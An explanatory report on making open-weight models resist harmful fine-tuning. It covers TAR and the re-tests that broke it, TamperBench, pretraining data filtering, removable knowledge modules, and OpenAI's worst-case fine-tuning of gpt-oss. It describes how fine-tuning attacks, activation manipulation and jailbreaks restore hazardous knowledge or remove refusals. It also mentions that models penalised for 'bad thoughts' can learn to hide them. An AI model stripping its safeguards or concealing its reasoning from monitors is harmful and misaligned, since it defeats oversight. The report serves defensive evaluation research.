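TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be durable. For unlearning, the researchers trained the model so that hazardous text set off random activity inside it, while it still processed ordinary text normally. On its own, this safeguard reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to 27.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back up to 61.6 percent on average.

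The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, for 64 steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples.
2. It measures how badly the safeguard fails in the attacked copy.
3. It estimates how different starting weights would have helped the safeguard hold, and adjusts the original model in that direction.
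4. It also adjusts the original to preserve its ordinary abilities.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to find starting weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning makes little progress. The researchers ran 750 rounds of it for unlearning and 100 for refusals.

### The objective

TAR looks for weights that keep two things low: the average failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack, and the loss of ordinary ability. In symbols:

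$$\text{minimise over } \theta:\quad w_S \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(A_i(\theta)\big) \;+\; w_R \cdot R(\theta)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights before any attack.
- $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the simulated attacks, and $A_i(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack number $i$. Adding up the $n$ results and dividing by $n$ gives their average.
- $S$ is high when the safeguard fails after the attack. The program measures it on examples that the simulated attacker hasn't trained on.
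- $R$ rises when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before this stage.
- $w_S$ and $w_R$ set how much each part counts.

The choice of $S$ matters a lot. Training the model to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible disrupted only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. For unlearning, TAR instead trains the model to stay uncertain after an attack, spreading its predictions as evenly as possible over its whole vocabulary. For refusals, it trains the attacked model to keep preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

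Raising $w_S$ from 1 to 4 made the safeguard more durable, lowering accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks from 39.9 to 35.2 percent. It also lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

The training objective averages over only the simulated attacks, so it doesn't reward resistance to any other kind, although some resistance may carry over. An early version of TAR, for example, did not simulate attackers who train on harmless and hazardous text in succession, and such attacks brought accuracy on hazardous biology back to 58.7 percent. After the researchers added a short version of these attacks to the simulation, the same attacks brought accuracy to only 29.7 percent. TAR can therefore fix a weakness its developer knows about, but an attacker can look for others.

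Longer simulated attacks also produced longer-lasting resistance but required more computation. Researchers are still pursuing this idea, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, usually 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. The hazardous questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself.

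| Domain | Hazardous questions, no TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no TAR | General knowledge, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In biology, accuracy returned to 61.3 percent after the same attacks with the most durable of the other unlearning methods tested, so TAR was a big improvement. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

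People could still adapt the model to some harmless uses. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and its hazardous biology score by only 2. But a user whose data included the restricted subject could end up with a model that performed poorly at everything.

TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary Llama 3. Before any fine-tuning, such prompts worked 31.4 percent of the time against the TAR model and 14.7 percent against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that resisting prompts before an attack wasn't their priority, but most people who misuse a model will start with prompts, and this version of TAR made misuse easier for them.

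### The re-tests

The first version of the TAR paper made the stronger claim that the safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on the published biology model with attacks of 1,000 steps.

They first repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent accuracy. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent, not far below the undefended model. Small changes to the attack settings made the attacks succeed more consistently without noticeably more computation.

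Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced their original result to a software bug, which had made their test attacks present examples in orders the model had already faced in training. After they fixed it, resistance held for 500 steps across different orders but became unpredictable by 1,000. They therefore revised the paper to claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands, which is consistent with most of the re-test results.

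The re-tests also cast doubt on whether the model had unlearned anything. The first published version scored close to chance on questions in the standard format, but above 45 percent on the same questions in chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which did not have the problem.

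But even the second version recovered much of its hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on data that shouldn't have contained any. A model can't learn facts from text that leaves them out, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. RepNoise, another method meant to remove harmful information, had the same problem. After its developers applied it to a Llama 2 chat model, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

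The second TAR model also had worse side effects than the general knowledge scores suggested. It often responded with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and on programming problems from 54.7 to 21.1 percent. It also complied more often with harmful requests in general. On one set, its compliance rate rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of Llama 3's original refusal training.

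### How to state a durability claim

Qi and colleagues object to judging a safeguard by its average result across attacks. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 trained on the same text with different settings. Only two used a common, less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that largely broke the safeguard, as the original paper had reported.

Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 27 percent and two raise it to 65 percent. The average, just under 30 percent, makes the safeguard look successful, but an attacker can try all 28 in private and needs only one of the two that worked.

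The rating of a burglar-resistant safe is a better template for such claims. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer can similarly state which modifications a safeguard withstands and for how long.

Qi and colleagues advise developers to design attacks against the specific defence being tested, repeat them with different random orders and report the worst result. They also recommend testing a wide range of the model's ordinary abilities. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, a developer should check whether the knowledge returns when the question format changes or after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

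By that standard, TAR's fairly narrow claim would be that it withstands most of the listed attacks for 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, while lowering the model's general-knowledge score by about 10 points. That result is still useful to researchers, but much weaker than most people would expect from the phrase "tamper-resistant".

Measuring a model only before and after an attack can also hide how long its safeguard lasted. If two safeguards have both failed by step 1,000 of fine-tuning, one may have failed at step 50 and the other at step 900. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, therefore tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and compares models using a measure called the tamper resistance integral.

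### TamperBench

Each new defence tends to come with its own tests, which makes results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

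Eight of the nine attacks fine-tuned the weights, two of them on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. The ninth altered the model's internal activity as it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

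The researchers ignored any result in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general ability, because otherwise an attack could look successful while ruining the model. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's general ability score fell from 59 to 18 percent, which may leave it of little use to a criminal.

Every model failed badly against at least one attack, with a worst score above 0.74. The TAR version of Llama 3 did somewhat better than the undefended one, at 0.76 compared with 0.88. However, it scored only about 18 percent on general ability before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

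The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. The results, averaged over the malicious attacks, give a rough ranking:

- TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended up within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models that already had safety training or other post-training.
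- CTRL and T-Vaccine still allowed scores of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, and reduced their general ability from between 38 and 46 percent to between 7 and 9 percent.

TAR does slightly better than the others, but a developer could not rely on any of the seven as a defence. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

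An important limitation of TamperBench as a test of TAR is that it doesn't measure whether models have lost dangerous knowledge, which is where TAR had its best results. It measures whether models answer harmful requests, and its results are consistent with the small improvement in refusals that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported.

### What a few hundred steps are worth

Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

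That wouldn't cost an attacker much. A forum post called *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a small model cost about $200 in one experiment. At that rate, 500 steps would cost about $10. Steps on a larger model cost more, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. An attacker also may not need to fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost.

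The argument for these methods is that they may work against less capable or less determined users. Someone who runs a standard fine-tuning script once and gets nonsense may give up. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own data isn't trying to remove the safeguards, and the evidence for milder cases like this is more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful examples. Adjusting Booster's settings reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. When the researchers fine-tuned the published CRL model and ordinary Llama 3 on harmless data, the CRL model held up somewhat better, with a harmfulness score of 0.26 compared with 0.35.

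Even these users will benefit only if they choose the protected model. A business is unlikely to accept TAR's losses in mathematics and programming when it can download the ordinary Llama 3.

Tamper-resistant training makes some extra work for a determined attacker, but the developer can't rely on it to stop one. A developer worried about such attackers still has to test what the model can do without the safeguard, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If those capabilities are too dangerous, a more promising approach is to filter the relevant knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of recovering it.

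## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering the pretraining data withstands later fine-tuning. The team, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on the same text with certain biology removed. They then tried to train the missing biology back into the filtered models.

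Like the TAR experiments, Deep Ignorance targeted "proxy" knowledge, in this case facts from published biology papers that are close to dangerous work but fairly harmless.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The main training set had about 410 million web documents, too many for a large language model to check one by one, so the filter worked in two passes.

The first pass was a keyword search. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as proxy material, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms that were common enough in those papers relative to general biology. A program then flagged every document containing at least two of these terms. The search needs no graphics processors, and it cleared 91.6 percent of the main training set without further review.

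In a test, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the proxy documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were proxy material. The list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so it could easily flag a newspaper article about Covid vaccines.

In the second pass, a small classifier scored the flagged documents. Its training examples were mostly scientific papers, which look very different from most web pages, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They set the cutoff at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a fairly low score was enough to get a flagged document deleted.

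The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent from the final stage, which was shorter and had more scientific and instructional text. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5.0 percent. Another version used both the keyword list and the classifier throughout, with a cutoff of 0.5, and removed only 0.9 percent of the main-stage documents. This suggests that much of what the strictest version deleted was probably ordinary biology and medicine.

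Building the filter and running both passes on all the data added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train one model.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Other documents or repeated data replaced the deleted documents, so the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the multiple-choice test. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 and also ran a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and they check which answer it rates as most probable. Random guessing would score 25 percent on that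 version too.

| Filtering | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords only, then both passes in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both passes throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

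The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown, perhaps because some clues remained in the answers. Their ordinary abilities hardly changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come largely from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, so they are better evidence that filtering did no harm than that it helped.

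Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text. The two worked about equally well against people who can only type prompts. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt included worked examples, and filtering did better against prompts that a program had optimised. These results alone would give a company that keeps its weights private little reason to prefer filtering.

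### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on 24,453 proxy papers, making two passes through them for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training.

Most earlier studies stopped their attacks much sooner. Of the ten that "Deep Ignorance" lists, the longest ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step, and the TAR paper's attacks ran for 500. "Deep Ignorance" left TAR out of its comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to apply, so no test has compared TAR directly with filtering. Filtering would very likely have held up better, since other researchers had already broken TAR within 1,000 steps.

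The result was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biothreat scores stayed the same. A law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous biology knowledge by accident, a protection that Llama's refusals did not offer.

One surprisingly effective attack manipulated the filtered models' internal activity as they ran. It raised their scores on questions with the answer options shown, but not on those with the options hidden. The researchers suspect the attack made the models better at exploiting clues in the options.

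Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. The test ended at 10,000 steps, so it didn't measure the effect of 50,000.

*Deep Ignorance* argues that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting the training text. The proxy papers and the accompanying tests, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to make, and material for a real weapon would be harder to assemble. This argument is plausible for unpublished know-how but weaker for anything in the open literature, because the $200,000 also paid for writing exam questions, and an attacker needs only the papers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that leaving dangerous viruses out of the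 training data for open genetic-sequence models slows adversaries down but doesn't block them if the missing data is public.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

The researchers also tested how well filtered models use text supplied in the prompt. They had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of proxy papers, then tested their models on the questions with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well.

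O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage by searching doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about a model that could explain the passage to a novice or work out why an experiment had failed. These questions didn't test for those abilities, since each answer was already in the abstract.

This is the main reason Deep Ignorance recommends combining filtering with other defences. Circuit breaking made the models bad at answering biothreat questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding it to filtering also made models more resistant to worked examples and manipulation of their internal activity than filtering alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt. The added defence therefore helps against someone who downloads the model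 and connects it to a search tool, unless they also retrain it.

The team also had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with wrong facts and mixed these versions into the final stage of pretraining. The fake papers gave no convincing extra protection, and biothreat scores went up on several tests. The researchers suspect that the models picked up enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

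### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of bad examples.

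Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with requests require no special facts, and a model can learn them from almost any text. This explanation fits Meta's reasons for keeping toxic text in Llama 2's training data, but it remains a hypothesis, and the models in this comparison were small.

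Hacking is harder to filter out than virology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what a good coding assistant needs. Anthropic describes it as an open question whether some abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Moonshot nevertheless removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

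The biology results are limited because they come from models that had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72 percent on the original biothreat questions, compared with 53 percent for the team's unfiltered model. A stronger model might reconstruct more of the missing material from the general biology left in its training data.

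### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers spent much of their effort choosing a classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from a written policy, was the most accurate in their tests but too expensive to run on the whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the job and that did nearly as well.

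They also tried having Sonnet check what the small classifier had flagged, much as O'Brien's second pass checked the keyword list. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test documents, written by a language model, differed too much from real web pages. A filter can thus do very well on its own test and still fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of the finished model.

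Their chosen filter reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only the part of the score above guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

By the same calculation, O'Brien's best filter removed about half of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown, and all or nearly all of it when they were hidden. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored not far above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge.

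Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, and they list this as future work. The answer matters less to Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights private, than to a developer who publishes its models' weights.

Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that work like this is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that the companies that can afford it reveal very little about their pretraining. OpenAI, for instance, had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss.

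### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Models can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens. Their classifier might mark one sentence about food poisoning in an article on indoor farming, and the training program would then hide that sentence and train the model on the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

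Hiding the medical tokens worsened the largest model's predictions of medical text as much as training it with 7,000 times less computation would have. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards.

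The fine-tuning results are more mixed. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, an unlearning method, by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level. The attacker needed 13 times as much text after token hiding as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. That is far less than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. Medicine is a broader subject than their proxy biology, and more of it probably gets past a document filter, which may explain some of the difference.

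This experiment also bears on an old worry about filtering, that a model trained without data on a subject will be hard to teach to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training on medical questions. The model with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that a model trained without medical words only has to learn to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. If the result also holds for dangerous biology, a developer can filter the data and still train the model to decline questions instead of making up answers.

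### Knowledge in removable parts

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the restricted subject.
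2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the program updates only the reserved part.
3. On some of the other text, the program switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, an ordinary model learns from it like any other text. With this method, the reserved part of the model is already better at biology, so an unlabelled biology article tends to change that part most. Deleting that part then removes much of what the model learned from the article.

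Restoring the model's biology knowledge after the deletion took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering. A model treated with RMU needed only 50 steps. The deletion method made training about 5 percent less efficient.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. By removing different modules from one trained model, they could approximate five models trained on differently filtered data, using a fifth of the computation. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

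GRAM beat filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered model then predicted the restricted text as well as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training, while the GRAM model matched an unfiltered model 60 percent of the way through.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the risky modules before an open release and keep the full model for vetted users. Switching the modules off would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could turn them back on.

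It is too early to rely on GRAM. The fine-tuning attacks on it used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and nobody yet knows whether chat training would weaken the separation between modules. Roland and colleagues also note in their blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

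### The price of a late finding

If a red team finds, a month before release, that a finished model knows too much virology, the developer has to build a filter, clean the data, pretrain a new model from scratch, and repeat the chat and refusal training. The developer then has to red-team the new model, which may have different flaws. In O'Brien's experiment, a filter planned in advance added less than 1 percent to the computation. Applying the same filter after a late finding would add more than 100 times as much computation, because it would require a second full training run.

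One of the team's training runs took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors, and the computing contract for all its pretraining cost $476,000. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computation, or well over a year on the same machines. A large company would use far more processors, but it would still pay for the training twice and miss its release date.

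Repeating only the final stage would take much less compute, since that stage used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. But the model would already have trained on the dangerous documents in the main stage, and O'Brien and colleagues released no model trained this way. Unlearning takes even less compute, but it has the weaknesses that fine-tuning exposed in TAR and RMU. Deleting a removable module would take almost no compute, provided the developer had reserved one for the right subject before training began. A developer who had reserved a module for virology and then discovered a problem with chemistry would have to retrain.

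A developer who filters pretraining data therefore has to choose which subjects to remove before there is a finished model to test. Red-team findings from the previous model are often the best available guide.

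## gpt-oss: fine-tuning the model for harm before releasing it

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, after filtering their pretraining data and training them to refuse harmful requests. Before publishing the weights, it also fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking, then compared the result with models that people could already use. Meta had not described such a test for any Llama model.

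Both gpt-oss models handle only text, reason in writing before they answer, and have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### The fixes in the data and the weights

OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to screen the pretraining data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and was most concerned about hazardous biology. Wallace and colleagues say the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Reusing a filter takes little work, whereas training gpt-oss-120b a second time would have taken another 2.1 million hours on high-end graphics processors. But OpenAI doesn't report how much text the filters removed or how much dangerous text they missed, so outsiders can't judge them as they can the Deep Ignorance filter.

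After pretraining, OpenAI used a form of refusal training called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the developer's safety policy before it answers. Given the retired chemist prompt, such a model might reason that the story would contain a working recipe, which the policy forbids however the user asks for it.

The released gpt-oss models refused requests for forbidden content about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability. They scored within a point or two of it on a standard set of these requests and did better on a harder set that resembled real conversations. They resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) about as well as o4-mini did. The main exception was gpt-oss-20b, which did worse than o4-mini on requests for violent or illegal help in the harder set.

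OpenAI also trained the models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages. In tests where users tried to make the model reveal a password or say a phrase that its instructions told it to withhold, both models generally did worse than o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that deployers may be less able to stop jailbreaks by editing the system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. Editing the prompt is the quickest fix available to an ordinary business. The business can instead fine-tune the model against the jailbreaks it encounters, but that takes more work.

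OpenAI deliberately did not penalise gpt-oss for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning, because its earlier research had found that a model penalised this way can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Deployers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, but it may itself contain material that breaks OpenAI's policy, so the company advises them not to show it to users unfiltered.

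### Why OpenAI removed its own refusals

The shipped version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in all three areas the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not consider this enough for an open release. It had previously argued that tests of open weights should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify them, including fine-tuning.

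One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0 percent because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. The released model's score therefore measures its refusals and is almost no indication of its underlying knowledge.

This problem gets worse as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous biochemical and hacking abilities before and after removal increased with model size. A developer that tests only the shipped version will therefore tend to underestimate these abilities most in its largest models.

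For the worst-case fine-tuning test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. They also assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The attacker's seven-figure budget could cover the computing time needed to train an equally good model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million processor hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million. But the attacker would lack the expertise and the data, and would also have to pay for failed attempts. It is still sensible to leave out attackers who could build such a model, since they would have little need of OpenAI's.

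OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and with some changes to the training settings, the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. It used the methods and software behind its own reasoning models, so the simulated attacker was better equipped than most real ones would be. OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure and kept the modified weights private.

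OpenAI did not run the same test for AI self-improvement because it considered the model far from the threshold and thought a little more training would not change much. It also tested only the larger model, on the reasonable assumption that the smaller one was less capable.

### Biology: better than the experts at writing, worse at debugging

OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist questions and on using a web browser, which had raised its models' scores on such tests before. It also trained the model to find deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that it trailed human experts most at this task.

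The main comparison was with o3, a stronger hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. It ran four tests of its own:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
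| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The mistake in a procedure that isn't online | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The expert scores aren't directly comparable. The 80 percent for tacit knowledge is what the experts' most common answer to each question would score, while only about the top fifth of 12 experts reached the 36.4 percent for TroubleshootingBench.

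The one-point lead over o3 shouldn't count for much either. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, but OpenAI's model card for the release version puts o3 first on tacit knowledge as well.

The fine-tuned model could therefore write well about biological threats but was poor at troubleshooting failed procedures. This is somewhat reassuring, because a novice in a laboratory would need that help. Most of the improvement over the shipped model came from removing its refusals and training it to browse. An attacker could get much of the benefit without the specialist biology data, the hardest part for a novice to assemble.

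OpenAI also tried having several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve the scores. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that most of the copies lack.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3, which is less reassuring than OpenAI's own results. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, even when DeepSeek could browse the web. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, and judged that gpt-oss was still less reliable than o3 and went into less depth.

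### Rival models that arrived in the middle of the test

OpenAI considered both the absolute and the marginal biological risk of releasing gpt-oss. For absolute risk, it asked whether fine-tuning could take the model over the High threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuning could not. For marginal risk, it asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

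At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during this work. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On most tests, at least one open model now scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, though no single model did so consistently. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

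The timing helped OpenAI. If the company had finished before those two models appeared, it would have relied on DeepSeek for comparison, and the same gpt-oss weights would have looked like a clearer advance.

OpenAI did find some added capability on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three open rivals, both before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of biological risk. In the version of their paper for a 2026 conference, they call the net new harm "limited".

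### Half the biology data, no visible gap

The test also gave some evidence that halving the biology datasets had not worked. OpenAI had not made the same cut for o4-mini, which did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics, so a successful cut should have left gpt-oss worse than o4-mini at biology. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training they had used on gpt-oss and found that gpt-oss did no worse.

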